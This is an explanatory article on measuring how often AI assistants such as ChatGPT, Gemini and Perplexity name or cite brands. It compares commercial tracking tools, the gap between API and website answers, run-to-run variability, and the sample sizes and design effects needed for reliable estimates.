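# Measuring how often AI assistants recommend a brand

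## What is counted, and how an assistant comes to name a brand

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity answer shopping questions in a few paragraphs, naming some brands and leaving out others. How often an assistant names a brand matters to the brand's owner, who wants it named more often, and to researchers and auditors, who want to know whether assistants favour famous names, or whether somebody has tampered with a model or with the web pages it reads. Marketers call this frequency "AI visibility", but they use the term loosely. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) counted at least nine different quantities that researchers have measured as visibility.

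Suppose a shopper asks, "Which cordless vacuum should I buy for a small flat with a dog, under £300?" An assistant might reply (the brands are invented): "For dog hair I'd choose the Tarn 8, because its brush doesn't tangle. The Velmo Air is lighter and costs £60 less, so it's a good second choice. I'd avoid the Orrick S2, since many owners report that the battery fails within a year." Under the text it lists three web pages as sources: a consumer magazine's vacuum test, Velmo's product page, and a guide to filters from a fourth manufacturer, Dustley.

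This answer mentions three brands, recommends two of them (Tarn and Velmo) and picks Tarn as the best. Its mention of the third, Orrick, is unfavorable. The answer cites the websites of Velmo and Dustley, although its text never names Dustley, and Tarn has no citation. Counting only mentions would put Tarn, Velmo and Orrick level, while counting only citations would give Tarn a zero.

### Three measures

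To turn such events into frequencies, a researcher collects many runs. A run is one submission of one question to one assistant, giving one answer. Three measures then cover most of what people report:

mention rate = answers that name the brand at least once ÷ all answers

share of recommendation = recommendations of the brand ÷ recommendations of all brands in the same answers

citation rate = answers that list the brand's own website among their sources ÷ all answers

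For example, a set of 10 answers might contain 40 brand recommendations in total. If six of the answers recommend brand A once each and the other four don't mention it, brand A's mention rate is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and its share of recommendation is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

The share looks low because the answers list four brands on average. Even a brand recommended in all ten answers would have a share of only 25%. If the assistant began to list eight brands per answer and still recommended A in six of the ten, A's mention rate would stay at 60% but its share would fall to 7.5%. Shares add up to 100% across brands, so one brand's share can rise only if others fall, whereas every brand's mention rate can rise at once if answers list more brands. Vendors of tracking services often call a figure like the share of recommendation "share of voice".

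Citations can be counted in the same two ways. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Sielinski, who works for the AI-visibility firm IQRush, defines "citation prevalence" as the fraction of answers that cite a web domain at least once. For a brand's own domain, this is the citation rate. His "citation share" is the domain's citations divided by all citations in the sample, so a site that an answer cites five times gains more than a site it cites once.

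A citation rate depends on whether the denominator includes all answers, because many answers carry no sources. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent Swiss consumer questions to four assistants for *Don't Measure Once*, and only 42.2% of the ChatGPT runs returned a citation that they could extract. (The first author is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence as well as the University of St. Gallen.) A website that appeared in half of the runs with an extractable citation would have a citation rate of about 21% across all runs, but 50% if an analyst excluded the rest.

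### Model memory and retrieval

An assistant can come to name a brand in two ways. The first is through model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can use without looking up a web page. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities shaped by training. If its training text often praised a vacuum brand in discussions of dog hair, the model may well name that brand when a shopper asks about dog hair. Because the draw is random, asking the same question again can produce a different brand.

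An assistant can recognise a brand and still rarely recommend it. Martinez describes a preprint by Sharma (2026) on 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them. When the question asked only for a type of product, the startups' products came up in 3.32% of cases. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. This is one study of two assistants, but it shows why asking an assistant "Do you know Velmo?" is a poor test of whether it will recommend Velmo.

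The other route is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches outside documents, usually web pages, and the model reads them before it answers. The first step is deciding whether to search. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can turn search on manually.

If the assistant searches, it usually rewords the user's question first. ChatGPT typically turns it into one or more targeted queries, which the trade calls "fan-out". In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, for something narrower, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The queries can also reflect the user's location and saved notes. A request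 for good restaurants nearby can become "top restaurants San Francisco" if the user's IP address points to that city, and a saved note that the user is vegan can add the word "vegan". The same question from two people may therefore lead to different searches.

The search engine returns pages, the system ranks them, and only those near the top fit into the text that the model reads. The model writes the answer from these pages and its memory, and adds citations. A company can partly control whether its pages are eligible. OpenAI asks site owners to let its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, read their sites, but does not guarantee placement.

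Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product of these steps:

chance of a citation = chance of a search × chance that the search retrieves the page × chance that the answer cites a retrieved page

With made-up numbers, if the assistant searches in half of its runs, retrieves Velmo's page in 40% of those searches and cites the page half the time it retrieves it, the citation rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Even if a rewrite got the assistant to cite the page every time it retrieved it, the rate would only reach 20%. Mentions depend less on the brand's own site. Either the magazine's vacuum test or model memory could be enough for the assistant to mention Tarn.

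A single answer can also combine the two routes. In August 2026, Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches* asked ChatGPT for the best AI note-taking app, without naming any, and then examined the search queries in the data the browser had downloaded. The first query already contained Granola, Notion AI, Otter, Fireflies, Fathom, Mem and Limitless. No search results had come back yet, so the article concluded that the names came from the model. Nine more searches followed, most confined to the website of one product. In 21 of the 27 conversations the article checked, the first query included brand names that the user had not given.

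He concludes that a brand missing from the first query never gets looked at. His own example doesn't fully support this, since one of the later searches went to the site of Google's NotebookLM, which the first query had not named. All 27 conversations also came from one account, and he calls his percentages a direction rather than a measurement. According to OpenAI's help page, saved memories can shape ChatGPT's queries, so some of the names may also have come from the account's history. Still, the example is good evidence that model memory can influence what gets searched for, so a brand with a citation did not necessarily enter the answer through the cited page. Finding out how much a brand's frequency changes when search is off would take an experiment.

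ChatGPT may have only recently begun restricting many of its searches to a single website. That month, the software developer Simon Willison blogged about figures from a firm that tracks ChatGPT's search queries. For weeks, between 0.3% and 0.5% of the queries had restricted the search to a named site; on 8 August the share jumped to 16–17%. The figures cover only the prompts that the firm tracks automatically. Even so, mention rates from July and late August may describe two rather different systems, although both are called ChatGPT.

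Retrieval lets website owners try to influence an assistant's answers by changing their pages. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named this generative engine optimization, which means changing web content so that AI assistants name or cite it more often. The paper was released in November 2023 and presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2024. It tested nine ways of rewriting a page on a collection of 10,000 queries, with GPT-3.5 answering from the top five Google results. It measured a website's share of the answer's text, giving more weight to early sentences, and did not count brand mentions. Martinez works out that the well-known gain of "up to 40%" comes mainly from adding quotations to a page, which raised that share from 19.3% to 27.2%. The page was already among the five that the model read, so the result doesn't show whether a search would have found it.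 Later benchmarks have tried to address this, and *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) goes as far as publishing rewritten product pages on the open web.

### The quantity to be estimated

A mention rate from 10 answers, or from 10,000, is of interest mainly as an estimate of something larger. The thing a brand owner or an auditor wants to know is the chance that the assistant names the brand, averaged over the questions that real users ask, on a given assistant, in a given country and period. Written out:

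chance of a mention = sum over all questions of (how large a part of users' questions it makes up × chance that an answer to it names the brand)

Sielinski treats citation figures as estimates of an underlying distribution of responses, and repeated sampling can make those estimates more precise. Weighting the queries by how often people ask them is harder. He had ChatGPT generate 200 queries for each of his three product topics and kept the duplicates, assuming that queries the model generates often are probably ones that people ask often. Duplicates made up 24% of the queries about multivitamins and 7.5% of those about running gear. It is unknown whether the public's questions repeat in a similar pattern, and Sielinski lists the use of a model to write the queries as a possible source of distortion.

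Weighting questions wrongly can distort the result more than running them too few times. Suppose an assistant names Tarn in 80% of its answers about the best vacuum for pet hair and in 10% of its answers about the cheapest vacuum. If a fifth of real shoppers ask the first question and the rest ask the second, the true figure is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. A tracker that runs both questions equally often will get about 45%, and more runs won't correct the error.

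A measurement also has to define which questions it covers, because most of what people type into an assistant has nothing to do with buying. Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* reports an analysis by SparkToro, an audience-research company, of 41,961 ChatGPT conversations from January to October 2026. The 12,321 participants had linked their accounts to a data firm, Verso. After weighting to match the US population, 6.9% of conversations showed an intention to buy, and 12.1% of responses named any brand, product or business. Nearly every brand's mention rate would therefore be close to zero across all conversations, so a useful figure has to state its scope, for instance "questions about cordless vacuums". Panels like this one give outsiders their closest view of real questions, but people who agree to share their chat history may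 differ from those who don't, and weighting by age or sex cannot fully correct for that.

Only the companies that run the assistants have the full record of questions. Marketers can see neither which questions people ask nor how many people ask them, which Schulte and colleagues call an "observability gap". They wrote in April 2026 that the providers of language models offered nothing like Search Console, Google's tool for showing site owners their performance in ordinary search. The operators have since released some of this data. Microsoft was early, with a report in Bing Webmaster Tools that went into preview in February. It lists "grounding queries", which Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, took to be the phrases the system searches for rather than what users type. Microsoft later added a citation share for each grounding query. *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster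 Tools* defines this as the site's percentage of all citations shown for that query, with competitors' domains left out. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* breaks down appearances by page, country, date and device, but not by query.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with a dashboard for businesses, which defines a mention differently from the definition above. A spokesperson said in Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* that an online business gets a mention when ChatGPT references its website: "Just naming the brand doesn't count." Under that rule, the vacuum answer would count as a mention for Velmo but not for Tarn, the brand it recommended. The dashboard shows businesses the common themes of the conversations in which ChatGPT cites them, but not the individual prompts.

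Such a dashboard supplies only the numerator of a mention rate. Velmo might learn that ChatGPT referred to its site 3,000 times last month, but not how many people asked about vacuums and got an answer that left Velmo out. Digiday's *ChatGPT is about to show brands their mention count* describes how firms that sell visibility figures have mostly written their own questions instead, run them through the chatbot at scale and counted the brand mentions in the answers.

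## Commercial tracking panels and how their scores are made

More than 20 companies sell tools that claim to measure how often AI assistants name a brand. That count comes from guidelines that the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising trade body, published on 3 August 2026, as described by the marketing news site PPC Land. The tools all work in roughly the same way. The vendor or its customer writes a prompt panel, a fixed set of questions to ask repeatedly. Software sends each question to one or more assistants, saves the answers and finds the brand names in them. It may also judge whether each answer praises the brand. It then averages the results into a score.

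Sensible people can make different choices at each step. In the invented example below, two tools each collect 100 answers about cordless vacuums and look for Velmo, the brand from the last section. Velmo also sells vacuums under the name Pippin. The first row shows how many answers on the assistant's own website would name Velmo.

| Step | Tool A | Answers that count | Tool B | Answers that count |
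|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Velmo's own list, with many about small flats | 60 of 100 | Popular Google searches turned into questions | 40 of 100 |
| Access | The assistant's website | 60 of 100 | The programming interface, whose longer answers name more brands | 50 of 100 |
| Names | Counts Velmo and Pippin as one brand | 66 of 100 | Counts only the name Velmo | 50 of 100 |
| Praise | Counts every mention | 66 of 100 | Counts only recommendations | 35 of 100 |
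| Score | Mention rate: 66 ÷ 100 | 66% | Share of recommendation: 35 ÷ 350 for all brands | 10% |

Both scores are correct by their own definitions. The last step alone makes a large difference, because Tool B could equally have reported that 35% of answers recommend Velmo.

### Where the questions come from

 

Some tools start from a list of questions the customer supplies. *Part 1*, a help article from the tracking company Peec AI, advises customers to reword keywords from Google Search Console as conversational questions. Search Console lists only searches in which the customer's site appeared on Google, so a panel built this way may miss questions that don't lead anyone to the company. *The Most Valuable AI Search Data in Your Business*, an article by an Entrepreneur contributor, favors questions from sales calls and support tickets. These are in buyers' own words but come from people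 who had already found the company.

Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, starts from search data instead. Its tool Brand Radar draws on a database of 110 billion keywords and on "People Also Ask", the related questions that Google shows among its results, according to Bek in *Ahrefs Brand Radar Methodology* (updated 26 February 2026). Ahrefs then adds related subtopics that few people search for. It calls this "fanout", although here Ahrefs writes the extra questions, not the assistant. The result is about 14.5 million questions a month for ChatGPT and similar numbers for Perplexity and Gemini, so a customer can look up a brand without writing any questions. Semrush, which Adobe now owns, also keeps a ready-made prompt database. Adobe's *AI Visibility* documentation describes an overview that uses this database, so customers see results before their own questions have run.

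Profound, a competitor, objects that Ahrefs still bases its questions mainly on how people use Google. Tan (2026), in *AI adjusted volume*, defends Ahrefs' approach by arguing that people's underlying interests don't change when they move to an assistant. That is plausible for the topics people ask about but less so for how they word their questions, and Tan agrees that people write longer and more varied prompts to an assistant.

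Other vendors estimate demand from records of real prompts, collected from people who let a company log their browsing. Tan objects that these records miss prompts entered in desktop apps and through other routes, and that one long prompt may touch several topics. Counting it under each would overstate how many people ask. Ahrefs sells a competing method, but double counting is a real risk. The IAB wants vendors that use such volunteers to disclose how many there are, how they were recruited and what they receive in return. Generating variations of a few starting keywords is cheaper but, as Tan points out, does not measure demand directly.

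The mix of questions can greatly change a score. In *How to Build a Representative AI Search Prompt Library*, a consultant's guide updated in June 2026, Solis warns against panels that leave out product lines or include only questions that name the brand. Suppose Velmo appears in 25% of answers to 40 general questions. If ten questions such as "Is the Velmo Air any good?" are added, its mention rate rises to about 40%, because answers to such questions nearly always mention the brand.

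A panel's size also matters, and the IAB treats one with fewer than 50 questions as only exploratory. Digiday's *Marketers question expensive AI visibility tools as inconsistent results fuel skepticism* reports that Profound's smallest plan covers 50 prompts on ChatGPT alone, and the next covers 100 on three assistants. It also lists Ahrefs plans that include 5, 10 or 20 prompts chosen by the customer, separate from the large Brand Radar database.

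### Programming interface or consumer app

A tracker can put its questions to an assistant through an application programming interface (API) or by scraping. An API is a connection for software developers, who can choose the model and decide whether it may search the web. In scraping, software opens the assistant's ordinary website, types in the question and copies the resulting page.

Peec AI scrapes answers from the assistants' websites because API answers often differ. It lets the assistant decide whether to search, as it would for a logged-out visitor. Peec runs each question once a day on each assistant the customer selects, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and some agency plans offer weekly runs. According to Tan's *What is Brand Radar, and how to use it?*, Ahrefs's Brand Radar also uses the free websites, with no stored user data. It covers ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot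 and Google's two AI search features, and reaches Claude only through the API. Ahrefs refreshes the chatbot answers monthly, though customers can have their own questions run daily.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent comparison of the two methods in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots and ran each three times from the Netherlands. They sent each question to the API as soon as the website had answered, typically within a fifth of a second. On average, the website and API answers shared 12.0% of their displayed web domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

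These percentages are Jaccard overlaps. A Jaccard overlap is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. For example, two lists of ten brands with four in common have an overlap of 4 ÷ 16, or 25%.

Vendors have found similarly low overlap between the brands named in API answers and website answers. *Why You Cannot Track AI Visibility Through an API* (Kaleta, 2026) reports a test by Surfer, which sells scraped data. On 4 August 2026, Surfer collected 13,779 answers to 1,000 questions across five products. After it merged different spellings of brand names, the brands in the two sets of answers overlapped by 21.3% to 31.6%. Brandlight's *The UI vs API Gap* (2026) puts the overlap at 6% to 12%, with a different top recommendation in about six of every seven answers.

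The overlap figures alone don't establish Kaleta's conclusion that API data can't be trusted for tracking. If an assistant names each of 20 vacuum brands in half of its answers, at random, two of its answers will share about 5 of the 15 brands that appear in either, an overlap of 33%, even though every brand's mention rate is 50%. Surfer ran each question only once per method, and Kaleta acknowledges that some of the disagreement is ordinary variation. The Entrepreneur article cites research in which two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt shared 21.2% of their cited domains. The 12.0% in the Dutch test is lower, but the questions differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

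Averages over many questions are better evidence, because random variation largely cancels out. In Surfer's test, ChatGPT named 13.8 brands per answer through the API and 7.9 on the website, so a tracker that uses ChatGPT's API will probably overstate mention rates. Share of voice may be less distorted, since extra mentions of competitors also raise the denominator. In the same test, ChatGPT cited 3.1 sources per answer through the API and 12.1 on the website, while Perplexity cited more through its API than on its website.

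Whether website or API answers include sources more often can depend on the questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared the two with search on. For questions about social bias, 46.8% of website answers and 32.2% of API answers included at least one source. For questions about safety, the figures were 60.6% for the website and 73.9% for the API. No single correction factor would therefore turn API figures into website figures.

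Scraping has its own gaps. A fresh, logged-out session has no chat history or saved memories, while many users have both. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which personalization changed the answers in real users' sessions. Scrapers also depend on the website continuing to allow access and display the same information. Ahrefs has had to stop collecting new Grok answers after a policy change. Searchable, a tracker that gets about 98% of its ChatGPT data from scraping providers, acknowledges that its source counts could rise simply because OpenAI starts displaying more of what ChatGPT already does.

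### Finding names and judging praise

After collecting the answers, the software has to identify the brands they mention. Brand Radar uses string matching, which looks for an exact sequence of letters. This works poorly for a company like Monday.com, because a search for "Monday" also finds the day of the week and a search for "Monday.com" misses "Monday CRM". Ahrefs lets customers group several names as one brand.

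Deciding which names to count as one takes judgment. Detailed's *AI Search Response Consistency*, written by an Ahrefs employee who approves every variation by hand, counts "HubSpot" and "HubSpot CRM" together but keeps two Nike skipping ropes apart. It ignores brands that share a sentence with other companies, so "Tarn and Velmo both make good light vacuums" would count for neither. In Surfer's test, merging spellings raised brand overlap from 15.5–23.8% to the 21.3–31.6% given above.

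A plain count also treats "I'd avoid the Orrick S2" as a success for Orrick. The IAB therefore proposes a separate measure of how strongly an answer recommends a brand, and wants vendors to publish their scoring rules. Those rules can favour one assistant over another. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT answers that named a product expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. A tool that requires such wording would count few recommendations from Gemini, even if Gemini listed the same products as ChatGPT.

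Sentiment scores, which grade the tone of a mention, are harder still to interpret. *Google's AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a study by the marketing company BrightEdge that classed 2.3% of AI Overviews and 1.6% of ChatGPT answers as negative. The 44% in the headline is the relative difference, and the absolute difference is 0.7 percentage points. A classifier could produce a gap of that size by wrongly marking one in a hundred neutral answers as negative for only one of the two products. Google called the method flawed and the difference negligible.

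### Averaging the answers

Peec's main score is a mention rate, according to Peec AI's *How is visibility calculated?*. As with citation rates, the rate depends on which answers are in the denominator. In the Dutch test, 38.2% of Google searches produced an AI Overview that the researchers could read, so a brand's mention rate per overview would be more than twice its rate per search.

Combining scores from several assistants requires weighting each one. If Velmo's mention rate is 60% on ChatGPT and 20% on Perplexity, the simple average is 40%, but weighting ChatGPT nine to one to reflect its greater use gives 56%. The choice of weights matters because brands' positions differ between assistants. PPC Land cites a Semrush analysis of 126 million US prompts from January to April 2026, in which only 36 of more than 1,200 tracked brands made the top 100 on every platform in every month. The IAB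 asks vendors to report each platform separately and to disclose the weights behind any combined score.

Some tools also try to estimate audience size. Ahrefs multiplies the Google search volume of a related keyword by a ratio for each assistant, based on how many website visits the assistant sends compared with Google. If people search for the keyword 10,000 times a month and the ratio is 5%, the estimate is 500. But people who get their answer in the chat may never visit a website, so a ratio based on visits could understate how often they ask. Tan says the figure doesn't help measure how many people saw a brand in an AI response.

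### What marketers doubt, and what a trend can show

Agency executives told Digiday that they use the tools as a benchmark rather than a source of truth. Paul Dyer, who runs the agency /prompt, said that three tools given the same prompts produce "three different answers". He gave no figures, but the choices described above would be enough to cause such differences. Joseph Levi of Noise Media Group was more positive about using the tools to see how often a brand appears in different types of queries.

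Vendors concede part of the criticism. Patrick Reinhart of Conductor, which sells such software, told Baker in *Patrick Reinhart On The Golden Metric In AI Search* that there is "a lot of snake oil in the water". Ahrefs calls its metrics directional indicators. In SalesTechStar's *IQRush Joins IAB Working Group Focused on AI Visibility Measurement*, IQRush's chief executive, Todd Paris, says that a score change of several points may only reflect more variable answers. The IAB suggests reporting share of voice with its uncertainty, for example as 22% plus or minus 4 points. The next section covers how many runs that takes.

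A panel is most useful for following the same questions, asked in the same way, over time. If Velmo's mention rate rises from 30% to 45%, and repeated runs don't normally vary that much, the answers to those questions have changed, though not necessarily because of anything Velmo did. The IAB advises suspecting a change in the assistant when many brands' scores on it jump at once, and starting a new data series after a major update. Changes to the panel can also create a false trend. Ahrefs updates Brand Radar's questions monthly, so customers who want a fixed set need to track their own. Taylor (2026), in *Don't Let A Tool Lead Your AI Search Strategy*, advises companies to keep their prompts and raw answers so that they don't lose their history when they change vendors.

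### Checking a panel against the owners' data

Trends on a panel don't show how many real users saw the brand. A mention rate could be 45% whether a hundred people or a million asked those questions last month. Only the assistants' owners have those numbers, and the data they release is mostly about websites. Besides the Bing report described earlier, Microsoft offers a Citations feature in Clarity, its free website-analytics tool. It shows which of a site's pages AI answers cite, and how often. Microsoft made it generally available on 13 May 2026 and added a comparison with competitors by topic on 9 July.

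The Google and OpenAI reports described earlier also count websites rather than brand names. Velmo could therefore compare the trend in its tracker's citation rate with the trend in those reports, and question the panel if the two moved in opposite directions. It cannot check its mention rate this way, because none of the reports counts answers that name Velmo without referring to its site.

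## Repeated runs of the same question

A tracker that runs each question once a day, as Peec AI's does, records only one of the many answers the assistant could have given that day. A second run a minute later may name different brands. The more the answers vary between runs, the more runs it takes to estimate a mention rate reliably, and the harder it is to tell whether a change in the rate is due to chance.

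### How much two answers differ

Schulte and colleagues used Google's "People Also Ask" boxes to choose eight questions for each of four Swiss markets: running shoes, laptops, mobile and internet plans, and selling a house. They put the questions, in German, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Mode, Google's chat-style version of search. They collected daily answers to each question from 24 January to 20 March 2026, giving 45 or 46 days per market, though Gemini's data cover only about half of those days. Then, between 21 and 25 March, they ran each question up to ten times in succession on every assistant.

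They compared the answers in pairs, using the Jaccard overlap from the last section. This measure can make two answers seem more different than they are. If two answers each name four running-shoe brands and share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, even though half the brands in each answer also appear in the other.

| Market | Brands, next day | Brands, same day | Sources, next day | Sources, same day |
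|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 56% | 48% | 34% | 33% |
| Running shoes | 45% | 33% | 36% | 32% |
| Mobile and internet plans | 59% | 46% | 42% | 43% |
| Selling a house | – | – | 38% | 39% |

The researchers left house sales out of the brand comparison because only about half of those answers named a brand. Some of the remaining questions also give little reason to name a brand, such as "What is the 80% rule in running?" If one run mentions a brand and the next doesn't, the pair scores 0%, which lowers the average. Average overlap for individual questions ranged from below 20% to above 80%.

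### Chance and real change

In the Swiss data, sources overlapped about as much between answers from the same day as between answers a day apart. Same-day answers would have been much more alike if answers changed mainly because the web or the models had changed. Schulte and colleagues conclude that chance accounts for most of the instability.

In all three markets, however, brand lists from the same day overlapped less than lists from consecutive days. The passage of time can't cause that, so something else must have differed between the two collections. Gemini has less weight in the daily series because some of its days are missing, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. No assistant's same-day brand overlap averaged more than 49%, while the day-to-day average across the three markets was 53%. The source figures aren't fully comparable either, because the researchers dropped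 runs without citations only from the same-day comparison. The study is good evidence that chance alone can produce differences as large as those between one day and the next, but subtracting one column from the other won't give the amount of real change.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) provide cleaner evidence on this point in *Ask Again*. They put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with the location set to Germany and then to the United States. They ran each question 50 times per assistant and country, collecting 60,000 answers in four days of July 2026. Each set of 50 runs took only minutes, and answers further apart in time were no less alike. On average, two answers shared 60% of their listed items. This is higher than in the Swiss study, but only a fifth of the questions in *Ask Again* were about products. Many of the others were factual, so the right answer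 limited what an assistant could list.

Retrieval explained only a little of the variation these researchers saw. Even when two ChatGPT runs reported the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the same items in the same order. Some of the randomness may therefore arise when ChatGPT writes the answer, although the reported queries and sources don't fully record what the system retrieved.

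Over weeks, real changes in what assistants cite become important. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked citations for 90 days and examined why assistants cite some pages of a website more than others. Within a two-week window, 63–67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Two weeks later, only 40% of it still held for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%. A brand's mention rate may well be steadier than citations of individual pages, because many different pages can lead an assistant to the same brand.

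Ordinary search results also change, though less than assistants' answers, so companies that track their Google rankings have to deal with variation too. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the links in Google's ordinary results overlapped by 45% between collections at different times, the highest figure among the systems compared. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found ordinary Google results more consistent than those of Gemini and AI Overviews.

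### Uncertainty in an average over many questions

An assistant's mention rates can be steady even when two of its answers have little in common, as the example of the 20 vacuum brands showed. Sielinski measured how much an average over many answers varies, using data on the websites that assistants cite rather than the brands they recommend. He submitted his 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT once a day for nine days in February 2026. For running gear, he also repeated the whole set every ten minutes for about four hours, 25 times in all, so that the cited pages would have little time to change.

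Single answers varied about as much in Sielinski's study as in the Swiss study by Schulte and colleagues. The median overlap in cited websites between two runs of the same query was about 30% on Gemini, 33–40% on SearchGPT and 50% on Perplexity. Schulte and colleagues found a higher same-day source overlap on Gemini (51%) than on Perplexity (28%). The two studies used different languages and questions. The Swiss team also scraped the assistants' websites, while Sielinski took Perplexity's and SearchGPT's citations from their APIs. Neither study can establish that one assistant is generally more consistent than another.

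Despite this variation, some websites appeared consistently. On Gemini, 146 websites appeared in all nine daily samples for running gear, while 713 appeared in only one. The leading sites' shares of citations still varied. Over the four hours of ten-minute sampling, Tom's Guide received between 9.4% and 12.5% of SearchGPT's citations, and Runner's World between 12.0% and 14.6% of Perplexity's. (Sielinski also gives figures for Gemini, but writes elsewhere in the paper that he left Gemini out of this test.) A dashboard could therefore show Tom's Guide rising from 9.4% to 12.5% within a few hours by chance.

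To check whether the cited pages themselves had changed, Sielinski stored their text each day and compared it with the previous day's. Most pages stayed the same. He suspects that many of the differences came from items such as timestamps or advertisements.

He then used the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain each share was. From a sample of 200 answers, a computer draws 200 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers come up more than once and others not at all. It calculates the website's share in the new set and repeats the process 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The computer has to draw whole answers rather than single citations, because the citations in one answer come as a group, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow (Sielinski, 2026, *From Stochastic to Stable*).

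In one SearchGPT sample on running gear, Tom's Guide had a share of about 9.5% (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (interval 4.0% to 8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski warns against concluding that Tom's Guide is ahead. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is clear. An interval for the difference itself is a better check. Combining the two margins, roughly 3.5 and 2 points, gives a margin of about 4 points for the difference (√(3.5² + 2²)). The gap is 3.5 points, which is within that margin, so we can't tell from this sample which site SearchGPT cites more, though the estimate favours Tom's Guide.

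A confidence interval from one day covers only the chance variation on that day. On the first day of the bird-feeder series, National Geographic had 3.2% of Gemini's citations, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%, but on the other eight days its share was close to zero. Slower changes are also easy to miss. The ranking of cited websites for the same topic and assistant had an average correlation of 0.87 from one day to the next (1 would mean the same order), but only 0.69 between the first day and the last.

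### How many answers a mention rate needs

For a mention rate there is a simple formula. Suppose an assistant names Tarn with probability p, and a tracker collects n independent answers. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. A tracker that wants a margin of plus or minus e therefore needs 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) to equal e, which gives:

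n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

If Tarn's rate is near 30% and the margin should be plus or minus 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05², or about 323 answers. A margin of 10 points takes 81, because doubling the margin divides the number by four. A rate of 50% requires the most answers, 385 for a 5-point margin.

Sielinski's data fit this formula fairly well. He asked how many queries it takes to estimate a site's citation prevalence, the share of answers that cite it, with an interval 15 percentage points wide from end to end. For a site that appears in 30% of answers, the formula gives 143 queries. In his data, Gemini needed about 140 to 150 and Perplexity 100 to 140. SearchGPT, which cites far fewer sites per answer, needed only 60 to 80.

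The formula is unreliable when there are few answers or the rate is close to zero. If none of ten answers names Velmo, the formula gives a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even though a brand with a true rate of 25% will be missing from all ten answers about 6% of the time. Shares of voice need the bootstrap instead, as citation shares do, because the brands in one answer are sampled together.

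### Why ten runs don't count as ten answers

The 323 answers have to be independent, and repeated runs of one question aren't independent if the aim is a rate for the whole market. Suppose a tracker asks for the best vacuum for pet hair and the assistant names Tarn. It will probably name Tarn again when asked again. Nine more runs would improve the estimate for the pet hair question, but they wouldn't measure how often Tarn comes up when people ask for a cheap vacuum or a quiet one.

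Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per question, and ρ (rho) measures how alike those runs are. If every run of a question gives the same result, ρ is 1, and ten runs provide no more information than one. If the question makes no difference to whether the assistant names the brand, ρ is 0, and each run adds as much information as a run of a new question. With ten runs per question and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The tracker then needs 5.5 times as many answers, about 1,780 spread over 178 questions. The table shows other ways to reach the same precision of plus or minus 5 points.

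| Runs per question | Design effect | Questions needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 323 | 323 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 243 | 486 |
| 5 | 3 | 194 | 970 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 178 | 1,780 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 165 | 8,250 |

Asking 323 different questions once each is by far the cheapest. With fewer than 162 questions, no number of repeats would be enough.

These figures apply when a tracker treats its questions as a sample of everything shoppers might ask. Repeated runs help much more when a company only wants to know the mention rate on its existing panel of questions. With 50 questions, ten runs each, and again a rate of 30% and a ρ of 0.5, the 500 answers give the average rate on those questions to within about 3 points. The margin for the market as a whole is more than 9 points. A vendor could legitimately report either margin with the same score, so a customer should ask which one it is.

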